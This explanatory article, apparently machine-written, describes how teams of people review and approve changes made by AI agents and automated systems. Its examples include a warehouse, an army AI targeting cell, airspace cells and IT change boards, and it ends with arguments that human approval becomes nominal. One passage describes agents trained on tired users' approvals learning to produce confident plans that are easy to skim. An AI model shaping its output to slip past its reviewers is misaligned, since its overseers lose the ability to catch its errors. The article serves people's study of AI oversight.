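# Human coordination cells for overseeing AI-driven operations: structure, roles and failure modes

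## What a coordination cell is and what it decides

A coordination cell is a standing team of people who review the changes that an automated system makes or proposes, resolve conflicts between them, and approve or stop them. A change can be a delivery route, a code edit, a nominated target or a new software permission. The system may be an ordinary scheduling program or an AI agent, which uses a language model to plan and carry out a task over several steps. Either can produce more changes in an hour than one person can examine, and one system's changes often affect another's work. An organisation that wants people to answer for the results has to decide who reviews which changes, what information they receive and what power they have to refuse.

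"Coordination cell" is not a standard term for a human team that oversees AI-driven operations. Armed forces use "cell" for a small part of a headquarters staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Task Force Headquarters* (2018), the American manual for headquarters that combine several armed services, describes a cell as a subordinate organisation "formed around a specific process, capability, or activity", and its sample staff chart includes an Explosives Hazards Coordination Cell. Aviation has the European Aviation Crisis Coordination Cell, which the European Commission and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, set up on 19 May 2010, according to EUROCONTROL's *The EACCC*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/123* (2019), it has nine permanent members, who represent airports, airspace users and the military, among others. It helps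 to coordinate the response when a crisis disrupts air traffic and does not oversee AI.

Evidence on how well such teams work therefore comes from groups that do similar work under other names: military targeting cells, airspace management cells, remote-assistance centres for driverless cars, change boards in computing, and staff who supervise AI agents. A finding about targeting officers is primarily evidence about targeting, so applying it to a software company requires further argument.

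### Operator, board and auditor

The simplest form of human control is one operator with an "approve" button, who sees one request at a time, usually from one system, and has no duty to compare it with anything else. A cell has several people with different duties and a shared view of pending changes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread across an organisation, in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. "Deliberate" means that someone has assigned the overseers, trained them and given them a place in the organisation's structure. One of their examples is a control-centre team in which each person has set responsibilities. Adding people does not automatically improve oversight. When the same researchers mapped the oversight of an AI hiring system with two designated overseers,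 they found a risk that it would become unclear which of the two was responsible for what.

In the Joint Chiefs' manual, a board "meets with the purpose of gaining guidance or decision", usually under a senior chair, whereas a cell forms around a process and works for as long as the process runs. A board that meets monthly can rule that certain changes need two signatures, but someone else has to collect those signatures between meetings.

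An auditor may find the same errors as a cell, but only after the change has taken effect. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people halt or override single outputs before harm occurs, from slower work in which developers look for patterns in aggregate data over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. The cell belongs to the real-time layer and supplies records to the other two.

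### Four tasks

A cell's most basic task is to review changes by checking them against their purpose and evidence. Say an AI agent in an accounts office prepares to pay an invoice ten times the usual size. A reviewer opens the delivery note, finds a misplaced decimal point and sends the payment back.

The cell also looks for conflicts. Two changes conflict if they cannot both stand, or if each is safe alone but they are harmful together. For example, a school's booking program might give the hall to an exam while its maintenance program sends painters there on the same morning. Conflicts are harder to find than errors in a single change because neither change shows the problem on its own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for automatic checks on software agents, where a fixed rule can establish that an agent wrote outside its allowed directory, but judging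 whether a series of permitted actions together bypassed a control takes evidence from several places.

Some changes alter the rules, and the cell approves these separately. A class change moves an object, case or area into another category with different rules, as when a pharmacy's stock program moves a medicine from the open shelf to behind the counter. A role change alters what a person, machine or AI agent is assigned or permitted to do, as when a customer-service agent that could only read accounts is allowed to edit them. A wrong permission can do more damage than a single wrong payment because it can let through a thousand wrong payments that look legitimate in every later check.

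Finally, the cell can escalate a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge, or stop the work. For example, if a company's travel-booking software receives a director's order for a flight to a city that head office has put off limits, the reviewer freezes the booking and asks the head of security. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating AI agents in companies, lists situations that call for escalation, including absent authority, conflicting sources and unclear policy. In such cases the system should do nothing by default, escalate, or narrow the action. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, want reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access to its tools, roll back staged actions or force the work into manual mode. Without these powers, they warn, people can approve but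 cannot meaningfully intervene.

### Loops, gates and undoing a change

With a person in the loop, nothing happens until that person approves. With a person on the loop, the system acts while someone watches and can intervene. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), divides the ground more finely, into four levels:

- a person reviews and approves every action;
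- the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and a person can take over at any time;
- the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a preset amount;
- the agent needs no approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

One cell can work at several levels at once, in the loop for new permissions and on the loop for routine routes. Being on the loop protects only against harm that develops slowly enough for someone to interrupt it. A dispatcher watching a screen can call back a van on the wrong road, but not an email sent to the wrong customer.

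An approval gate is a point at which the system must wait for a person's decision. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the gates that several large companies have built share a logic: the agent pauses, presents structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets the reviewer edit an action as well as approve or reject it. In a looser arrangement, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls post-execution review, the agent acts first and people inspect the result before the agent commits it or continues.

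Where to put the gates is a separate choice. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes scoring types of action by risk and making the system wait for review only on high-consequence types, so that reviewers don't approve everything unchecked or miss the dangerous cases. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes three ways a review can start: designers declare a checkpoint in advance, an agent asks for help when it is uncertain, or the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) calls for a person when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. The last two depend on the software detecting its own problems. For class and role changes, a declared checkpoint looks safer, since an agent may be certain but wrong about what an area or a person is for.

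Escalation needs a fixed route as well as a willing superior. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* requires each flag to connect to the state that the escalation has paused, so the senior person decides on a situation that has not changed since the pause.

Rollback means undoing a change and restoring the earlier state. Changes often come in linked groups, and undoing only part of a group can be worse than undoing none of it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google Cloud's "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as one unit. When the earlier state can't be restored, *The CASE Framework* provides for compensating actions, which offset the first action as a refund offsets a payment.

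### One change, from proposal to rollback

In this invented example, people and robots share most aisles of a parcel warehouse. At 09:40, the warehouse system proposes two linked changes for 10:00. The first, a class change, would switch aisle 14 from "mixed" to "robots-only", so that robots could drive there at full speed and staff badges would no longer open its gates. The second, a role change, would move two workers who pick goods in aisle 14 to other duties, one in the packing hall and one at the returns desk. The system is technically able to make both changes alone, but the managers have set an approval gate for any change to an area's class or a worker's duties, so the system waits and aisle 14 stays mixed.

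The reviewer on duty sees this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Aisle 14 from mixed to robots-only; two workers to packing and returns |
| Reason | Robots slow down near people; forecast gain of 9% in parcels per hour |
| Evidence | Two weeks of aisle traffic; staff positions at 09:39 |
| Also affected | Robot speed limit, badge access, shift rota |
| Other changes nearby | Aisle 12 closed until 13:00 for floor repairs (approved Monday) |
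| Undo | Possible; ten minutes to clear the robots |

Fixed fields help catch some missing information. Reid and colleagues recommend them for messages between agents, along with a readable version for human overseers. In their example, one agent asks another in plain prose to book a contractor's flight and leaves out the departure airport. The second agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with an empty airport field would make the second agent stop and ask.

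Taken alone, the aisle 14 proposal is sound, and a reviewer with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would approve it. The reviewer in this case knows that staff in the packing hall reach the east fire exit through aisle 12 or aisle 14. Closing aisle 12 on Monday was safe because aisle 14 was open, but closing aisle 14 to people as well would cut the hall off from the exit. The repair scheduler and the warehouse system each worked correctly from their own records, but neither had a record that the aisles led to a fire exit.

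The reviewer can stop the proposal but cannot approve it. The safety lead approves changes to an area's class and the shift manager approves changes to workers' duties. Because the two changes are linked, both must sign. The engineer who set the system's output target that morning also sits in the cell but may not sign, because nobody should both initiate and approve a consequential action. Reid and colleagues extend this old organisational rule to AI agents.

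Waiting until 13:00, when aisle 12 reopens, would remove the immediate danger. It would still leave the hall with one route to the exit instead of two, and the fire plan belongs to the site director. The proposal stays frozen while the safety lead escalates it to the director, who replies at 10:05 that one route is enough as long as no more than 30 people work in the hall. The cell then edits the change so that the workers move at 13:00, a supervisor walks the aisle at 13:10 to confirm that it is empty, and the aisle becomes robots-only at 13:15, subject to the director's 30-person limit. The safety lead and the shift manager sign the edited change at 10:20.

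The log records the original proposal and which program made it, the screen as the reviewer saw it, the conflict, the director's answer, the edited version, both signatures with their times, and aisle 14's previous settings. *The CASE Framework* calls for signed decision chains like this, linking intent, context, actions and outcomes. If someone is hurt in aisle 14 in the spring, an investigator can read one record instead of piecing together the logs of several programs.

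At 15:00 a late delivery brings the packing hall to 34 people, which breaks the director's condition, so the cell rolls the change back. The robots first slow down and leave the aisle. The aisle then becomes mixed again, the badges work and the two workers return. If the badges worked first, people could walk in among robots at full speed, so the cell has stored the steps as one unit with a fixed sequence. The rollback cannot bring back parcels that left the building in the meantime. It also could not undo an injury, so the cell put its gate before the class change instead of relying on a rollback.

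Supporters of these cells believe that trained staff with clear duties, a shared view of the operation and the power to stop it will catch what the machines miss, as the reviewer does here. Others think human approval becomes a formality once changes arrive faster than anyone can examine them, and Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" in which people are held responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. Still others want people to make fewer decisions so they can concentrate on the serious ones, or want the system to slow down whenever its reviewers fall behind.

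## Approval by a staffed cell: seats, authority and the case for it

The warehouse in the example needed only one reviewer and two managers who signed. Cells with more work divide it among more seats. One person receives the machine's output, another checks it against the evidence, and a third compares it with everything already under way. A person with authority then decides, an operator carries out the decision, and a clerk or a program keeps the record. When there is little work, one person may fill several seats. The work is divided differently in an American army targeting cell, which uses AI, in Europe's airspace management cells, which use ordinary planning software, and in the change advisory boards that assess changes to computer systems.

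### From detection to strike in the 18th Airborne Corps

The 18th Airborne Corps is a headquarters that the US Army keeps ready for rapid deployment. It has rebuilt its targeting work around Maven Smart System, a map-based program that collects data from satellites, drones and other sensors, marks possible targets with AI, and carries strike requests from one desk to the next. The program grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Its main software supplier is Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The corps practises with Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill said in a conference speech that the series began as an artillery exercise in which AI identified potential targets and staff passed them digitally "to a shooter"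 (MeriTalk, 2024).

A targeting officer in the corps described the workflow in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Together with Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the corps and its contractors developed Maven, his account gives this sequence:

1. A satellite passes over an area, and computer-vision models mark objects of the types they have learned to recognise, such as missile launchers, towed guns and radars. The marks appear on a map that the whole staff can see at the same time.
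2. Image analysts accept or reject the marks. Developers use their answers to improve the models.
3. The analysts and a field artillery intelligence officer vet what remains against three documents that the commander has already approved: a list of the most valuable kinds of target, the standards that a sighting has to meet before it counts as a target, and a guide to what to attack with and to what effect.
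4. Staff rank the surviving targets in Target Workbench, an application inside Maven, and match them to weapons.
5. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. After approval, the order goes to the artillery's fire-control system or over a data link to an aircraft.
7. Analysts examine the damage, and Maven can store their assessment.

According to CSIS, an algorithm helps match targets to weapons by proposing and ranking the aircraft or guns available for a strike. The user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel before ordering one.

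In this sequence, the analyst who accepts a mark confirms that the object is, say, a missile launcher, while the officer who approves the request decides that the corps may strike it and should do so now. The officer starts from the analyst's label, even if it is wrong, so the approval is not an independent check on that label unless the officer goes back to the image.

The commander exercises much of the authority in advance, through three documents that set out which kinds of target matter and which weapons suit them. Staff can then handle ordinary cases without asking again. Sensitive targets go through a separate review, which the corps completed within two hours in a January 2023 exercise. Probasco reports that Maven also limits what each person can see and do according to role and security clearance. This lets officers from allied countries work on the same system without seeing everything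 in it.

Even with a shared map, someone has to look for conflicts among the rockets, drones and aircraft using the same air and the friendly troops moving beneath them. American divisions, the formations below a corps, give this job to a joint air-ground integration centre. The Field Artillery Association's *JAGIC* calls it, at its simplest, "a seating arrangement". It was written by officers of the 82nd Airborne Division, who trained eight allied and partner headquarters in the method during 2024. The centre puts the people who control artillery, army helicopters, air defence and air force strikes in one place with intelligence staff, ground units and liaison officers, so that each can object before anyone fires. One common mistake the officers saw was to fill the centre with artillery specialists, which lets the team fire quickly but leaves it with nobody who knows where the helicopters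 are.

The centre's authority is narrow. It carries out decisions that the commander has already made at a targeting board, and its leaders may decide only within the commander's guidance. Its members also stay out of planning. They deal with the next 24 hours, a separate team works on the period from 24 to 96 hours ahead, and planners work beyond 120 hours. The officers' reason is that people who keep leaving their seats for planning meetings cannot run the current fight.

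This separation requires a handover, because the people who execute the plan did not write it. The planning division hands over four products: a timetable of targets, aircraft and expected events; the commander's targeting rules; a worksheet of technical details; and a map of the boundaries and control measures in force. Documents alone are not enough, so the planners also brief the centre. The centre's chief may also explain the next day's plan back to the commander during the approval meeting, which lets the commander correct any misunderstanding before the plan takes effect.

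### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence for a small cell with good software is a comparison of staff numbers. Probasco found that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The 2003 cell handled targets that appeared at short notice, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) makes the stronger claim that 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000.

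Records from 2003 cast doubt on the stronger version. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article written during the war, describes the cell as a 25-person team. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an official set of figures on the air campaign, lists 1,966 people in the entire air operations centre on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. The famous figure of 2,000 probably refers to the whole centre, since it is so close to 1,966.

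Sudden targets were a small part of that centre's work. In 30 days it ran a campaign of 41,404 sorties, with refuelling, rescue and airspace control, and cleared airspace 414 times for Army ballistic missiles and about 750 times for Tomahawk cruise missiles. In the same period, aircraft flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, which meant leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against mobile or otherwise important targets that staff handled with the same tools. Together, these averaged a little more than one mission an hour.

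Counting only the people at desks, the comparison may be closer to 20 against 25, with an unknown share of the other 1,900 or so in support. The figure of 20 also leaves out help the modern cell receives. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced image-recognition models for Maven, at least 21 companies worked on the system, and Probasco's team watched company engineers sit beside soldiers during an exercise, teaching them the software and collecting complaints. The work also differed, since the corps was mainly directing artillery, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves describe planning air strikes as significantly more complex.

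The comparison measured speed and output for a given number of people, in exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. It did not measure accuracy of judgement. Probasco gives no rate at which analysts accepted false marks or rejected true ones, and exercises on a range in North Carolina don't test whether a cell can tell a military truck from a civilian one in a crowded town. CSIS cites the same comparison as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity and states elsewhere that the system can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but the comparison is relevant only to the claim about speed.

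CSIS also reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. That multiple depends heavily on what one counts. The Air Force's 2003 figures list about 19,900 aim points struck in 30 days, or some 660 a day. An aim point is one spot for a weapon to hit, and a single target can contain several. Most of those strikes came from aircraft supporting ground troops or patrolling set zones, which takes less central planning. Even allowing for both differences, a tenfold rise in total striking power looks unlikely, and a large rise in planned targets per staff member is easier to believe.

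Automated data handling is a good explanation for such a rise. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the work used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven at its start, estimated that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, his figures imply that software that did all the gathering would give each analyst about 33 times as long to think, but not that an analyst could make each judgement 33 times as fast. Maven most clearly reduces the number of people needed to fetch, copy and forward information, and is much weaker evidence of how few people can do the checking and deciding.

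### Airspace cells and the daily plan

Europe's airspace management cells work more slowly, and they manage airspace that air forces need for training and airlines want to fly straight through. Under an arrangement called the flexible use of airspace, a country reserves a block for whoever needs it and reopens it afterwards, rather than keeping it permanently civil or military. EUROCONTROL's *Civil/Military Cooperation Airspace Management Flexible Use of Airspace* (2025) gives the purpose as the economic use of shared airspace, through closer cooperation and real-time coordination between civil and military units. Each reservation is a temporary class change, because different rules apply in the block for a few hours.

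The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2150/2005* (2005) divides the work into three levels, according to how far ahead people decide:

- At level 1, the strategic level, national civil and military authorities decide which areas and routes exist, who has priority and how users negotiate.
- At level 2, the pre-tactical level, the airspace management cell allocates those areas for the following day.
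- At level 3, the tactical level, civil and military controllers open, change or release the areas in real time.

The preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2005) calls these functions "separate, but closely interdependent". A cell cannot give priority to a fighter exercise if the national authorities have not said when exercises come first, and its plan is useless if controllers do not know that the exercise has finished early.

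Where civil and military authorities both manage a country's airspace, the cell has staff from both. Each day, air bases and other users request areas at particular times and heights, and civil traffic managers say where they expect heavy demand. The cell looks for overlaps, applies the priority rules and negotiates. Suppose a fighter squadron wants a block from 10:00 to 12:00, when forty airliners would normally cross it. The cell might offer the squadron 13:00 to 15:00, or the same hours with a lower ceiling so that the airliners can pass above. It then publishes its decisions in an airspace use plan for the next day, which also serves as the record, and issues an updated plan if something changes. Airlines and air traffic managers across Europe plan their routes around these documents.

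On the day, planning systems notify the affected control units when an area is about to become active, when it becomes active, and when someone changes or releases it, according to the European ATM Master Plan, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management. The programme is also moving countries towards a "full rolling" process, covered in its *AOM19.3 Full Rolling ASM/ATFCM Process and ASM Information Sharing* (2022), in which cells revise the plan continually instead of relying on one main edition a day. This wastes less airspace, but it replaces a daily decision with many smaller ones, each of which has to reach every controller it affects.

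A cell can move a training area within an afternoon, but changing the procedures themselves, such as ending the need for a military signature on training areas, takes much longer. According to *Regulation 2150/2005 Common Rules for the Flexible Use of Airspace (FUA)*, a summary of the law, anyone who wants to change how flexible use operates must first complete a safety assessment. Three groups of reviewers examined the cells' handbook, EUROCONTROL's *ERNIP Part 3* (2021), between September and November 2021 before its final approval.

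Air traffic control rooms split the work again, between two people at one position. Finck's *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams* describes the usual division. The executive controller talks to the pilots, issues instructions and keeps the aircraft apart. The planner controller coordinates with neighbouring sectors, watches which aircraft are about to enter and leave, plans the traffic and backs up the executive. The warning tools are similarly divided by how far ahead they look. A planning tool looks for possible conflicts up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead, another checks over 5 to 8 minutes whether an instruction will resolve one, and a final alarm gives 1 or 2 minutes' warning. A person busy with the next two minutes cannot also search the next thirty, which is a good reason for other kinds of cell to have a separate seat for conflicts.

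Finck also describes flight-centric control, a design that does not divide work by area. Each controller follows particular aircraft across a large region, so two aircraft on converging paths may have different controllers. An algorithm identifies which aircraft a change of course would affect least and assigns the conflict to that aircraft's controller. The other controller watches but does not act. A software company whose AI agents work on overlapping projects would need a similar rule, since two reviewers who both see a conflict may each assume that the other is dealing with it.

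Air traffic controllers have one of the most exact shift handovers. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure, the incoming controller first studies the position, then receives a spoken briefing that follows a checklist. The two agree on when responsibility passes, so one identifiable person is always in charge. Afterwards they review the position for anything the briefing missed. For a cell that reviews AI agents, the checklist would need to cover paused changes, open escalations and any approval with a condition attached, such as the 30-person limit in the warehouse.

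### The change advisory board

Computing has a similar problem to the airspace cell's, because many teams want to change systems that others rely on. A change advisory board assesses proposed changes to live systems, such as a new database version or a different firewall rule. The practice spread through ITIL, a body of guidance on running computer services that began in the British government in the 1980s. A change manager usually chairs the board. The members come from the teams that run the servers and networks, software development, security and the help desk, which will take the calls if something breaks. Another member represents the part of the business that uses the system. Membership varies with the agenda, so a change to the payroll system brings in someone from payroll.

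ITIL sorts changes into three categories:

- Standard changes are routine, low in risk and well understood, such as replacing a laptop. The organisation approves the type once, and staff then follow a set procedure without asking again.
- Normal changes need an individual assessment. Small ones may go to a team leader, and larger ones go to the board.
- Emergency changes cannot wait, because a service is down or an attacker is using a security hole.

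For a normal change, an engineer files a request that gives the reason, the systems affected, the test results, the proposed time and a plan for backing out. The change manager checks that the request is complete and circulates it. The board then discusses the risk and checks a shared calendar of changes for conflicts, such as one team planning to restart a database on the night another team needs it for the monthly accounts. The board advises, but the change manager or another designated authority decides. Engineers make the change in the agreed period, check that the service works, and back out if it doesn't. Someone then closes the record, and a failed change usually gets a review.

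In an emergency, the change manager calls a smaller group, often by telephone. It might consist of the engineer on duty, a security specialist and a manager who can accept the risk. They may agree to shorten the testing and complete the paperwork afterwards. Teams can learn to describe ordinary work as urgent to avoid the queue, so a careful organisation counts its emergency changes and investigates any rise.

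The standard category matters most when AI agents make changes, because an agent can make standard changes at any hour without involving a person. Moving a type of change from normal to standard therefore applies to every change of that type, as a new permission would. More recent ITIL guidance also allows different authorities for different types of change, including a colleague who reviews the work directly. One reason is that waiting for a weekly meeting can delay harmless changes for days, and researchers dispute whether formal boards reduce failures at all.

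### Time, authority and reversibility

| | Targeting cell | Airspace management cell | Change advisory board | Common to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time per decision** | Minutes; up to two hours for a sensitive target in one exercise | Hours for the daily plan, less for an update | Days for a normal change; minutes or hours in an emergency | Urgent cases have a shorter route |
| **Authority** | Officers approve strikes within the commander's guidance | Joint staff allocate areas under national priority rules | The board advises; a designated manager decides | Someone more senior sets the limits beforehand |
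| **Reversibility** | None once the weapon hits | High before aircraft enter the area, lower once they are inside | Often high with a tested back-out plan; low for lost or leaked data | Stopping early is easier than undoing later |
| **Conflicts** | Aircraft, friendly troops and other strikes | Military areas and civil routes | Changes to the same service or at the same time | Staff compare each item with others under way |
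| **Record** | Target data and damage assessment | Published plan and its updates | Request, decision and review | Later shifts can see what the cell decided |

Targeting cells have less time than change boards, though their decisions are harder to reverse. A targeting cell may have ten minutes to approve a strike that nobody can undo, while a change board can spend three days on a software update that would take engineers ten minutes to roll back. The targeting cell therefore settles as much of the decision as it can beforehand, under less pressure, through the commander's lists and rules. These work for cases the commander foresaw, but they give little help when an object fits the rules and is still the wrong thing to hit.

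An organisation that builds a cell for AI agents can avoid some of this mismatch. It usually controls its own deadlines and can hold an irreversible change until the cell approves it, whereas an army under fire or an air traffic controller with two converging aircraft can't delay.

### Why people should approve

Supporters of approval by a cell argue partly that a person may know something that never entered the data, as the warehouse reviewer knew about the fire exit. In a real example, soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less reliable and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also reports that operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. The algorithm's output alone could not have been a sufficient warning, because AI classifiers can report a wrong label with high confidence, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point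 out.

The human advantage in context can shrink, though, because software can now search material that targeting staff rarely had time to read. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration in which tools in Target Workbench scanned unstructured data for signs of civilians. By 2024 one American command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS. A reviewer who reads only the screen may soon know less than the system does. The argument from context is strongest for people who bring information from elsewhere, such as an air force officer who has just spoken to a pilot, or a payroll clerk who knows that this month's run is a day early. A cell of generalists who all watch the same display loses much of that benefit.

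Another argument for approval by a staffed cell is that it keeps a person responsible for the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. Georgia Tech (2026) also describes Maven-like systems as aids to analysis and planning that leave the decision to people. Apart from any legal duty, this is useful in practice because a named officer can explain a decision to an inquiry, lose a command over it, or refuse an order that seems wrong. Nobody can hold a program to account, even if it keeps a perfect log, and the engineers who wrote it may know nothing about the place where it was used.

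Responsibility in a cell, however, rarely rests with one person. If a strike hits the wrong building, the fault may lie with the analyst who accepted the label, the officer who approved the request or the commander whose list made that kind of building a priority. Gaube and colleagues warn against responsibility without control and add that an overseer must also understand when action is needed. Good cells deal with this by assigning each seat a question its holder can answer. The analyst is responsible for the label, the airspace officer for the flight path, and the approver for the decision to act.

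The claim about small teams adds cost to these arguments. If software does the gathering and copying, an organisation can afford to keep people for the work that needs them. The 18th Airborne's results partly support this, and its leaders hope to extend the approach to 1,000 decisions an hour. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things oversight can achieve, from easiest to hardest: people take over when the system fails, people catch its errors, or people and system together do better than either alone. Supporters of small cells usually claim the third. Staff numbers aren't enough to establish it, because that requires comparing decisions made with and without the people.

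The case for approval by people also depends heavily on how an organisation uses the time its software saves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want the armed forces to adopt more of these systems, note that staff freed from assembling an ammunition plan could either react faster or spend longer than they can today on review and alternatives. One risk they list is pressure from leaders who see the data moving faster and conclude that the judgement needs fewer people and less time as well. If two cells of 20 have the same seats and formal authority, the case for approval by people is much stronger for one that uses its software to examine each target more carefully than for one that uses it to approve fifty times as many targets.

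## The case that human approval is nominal at machine speed

Sceptics of human approval expect most organisations to spend the time their software saves on more changes rather than on longer reviews. The cell then keeps its seats, screens and signatures while the checking behind them fades, and nobody has to be lazy for this to happen. The argument runs as follows:

1. An automated system produces more changes each month while the number of reviewers stays about the same, so each change gets less time.
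2. Nearly all the changes are sound, so a careful reviewer and one who simply clicks "approve" get the same result almost every time.
3. Approving becomes a habit.
4. Reviewers who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it, and would miss some bad changes even on a day when they looked hard.
5. The organisation still needs a signature, for the law or its own rules, and the reviewer still supplies one.
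6. When a bad change gets through, the blame falls on whoever signed.

Suppose one change in 500 is harmful and a reviewer handles 200 changes a day. The reviewer receives a harmful change every two and a half days on average, and its effects may appear weeks later in another department. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.8% of the time and finishes sooner than one who reads each change.

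### How approving becomes a habit

The claim that reviewers face rising volume is plausible, though writers often make it without measurements. *The Accelerated Swivel Chair* (Bhasker, 2026), an opinion piece on Carleton University's website, compares today's reviewers with the office workers who used to copy data by hand between unconnected computer systems. Those workers' own speed limited how much they had to handle, but AI systems can produce thousands of recommendations an hour. Bhasker thinks the person checking them ends up only "nominally placed" in the loop. That person often sees a short summary of material the system processed in full, so extra time alone would not make the check real.

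In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which someone who has to approve one prompt after another to keep an AI agent working eventually stops paying close attention to them. They also argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of these systems weakens the attention and critical thinking that supervision requires. They describe a possible feedback loop as well. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim.

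This is a position paper with no new experiment, and the work it draws on is uneven. The most relevant study found that experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity is much less relevant to reviewing a database change. No one has yet shown the feedback loop operating from start to finish. The paper is also mainly about people who supervise an agent doing their own work and therefore want it to finish. A reviewer in a cell faces the same repetition but need not have the same interest in approving.

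Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collects older evidence from studies of government officials who work with algorithmic advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, which raised detention rates, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Habitual approval is therefore a real danger, but people don't always fall into it, and some who override the algorithm make decisions worse.

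### What reviewers lose when they only review

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the loss of practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where a computer did the normal work and a person took over when something went wrong. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched for months may have become a beginner again, and has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who answers an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants were former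 manual operators, and that their successors would never have had the skills.

She also thought that part of the job was impossible. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person and consider more factors. The operator then can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator's judgement of the result is a weak test.

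Bainbridge reported no new data. Her strongest evidence comes from laboratory research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. That limit applies to a person on the loop, such as someone watching warehouse robots that rarely fail. It is weak evidence about a reviewer at an approval gate, who has a constant stream of requests, though people in both roles risk losing their skills.

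Whether the cell faces an "impossible task" depends on what it is checking. A reviewer who tries to redo the machine's calculation will fail. The warehouse reviewer who stopped the aisle 14 change didn't need to calculate better than the software, because the reviewer knew about a fire exit that was missing from its records. A human check can therefore still be useful, though reviewers may stop acquiring such outside knowledge if they spend every shift at a screen.

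### Rules that a signature can satisfy

Green's research explains why nominal human sign-off persists. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and as worded, almost any human involvement avoids the restriction. Fourteen stress the official's discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human input, but none of them defines it precisely. Together, these seven suggest that an overseer should understand how the algorithm works, consider other information and be free to disagree.

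Green doubts that these conditions are enough. Officials who are free to disagree often do so in the wrong cases. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. Some guidance treats a decision as automated if the official agrees with the machine too often. Green responds that an agency should repair or drop an algorithm that needs frequent overruling.

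The survey shows what the rules require, but Green's conclusion that people can't meet them rests on other researchers' studies. Many of those studies are about one person weighing one prediction, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which is a different job from that of a team comparing changes with each other. Green also calls the possible benefit of better-designed oversight an "open empirical question". He proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to publish evidence that its human oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm.

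### Who takes the blame

Supporters of approval value it partly because it leaves a named person responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

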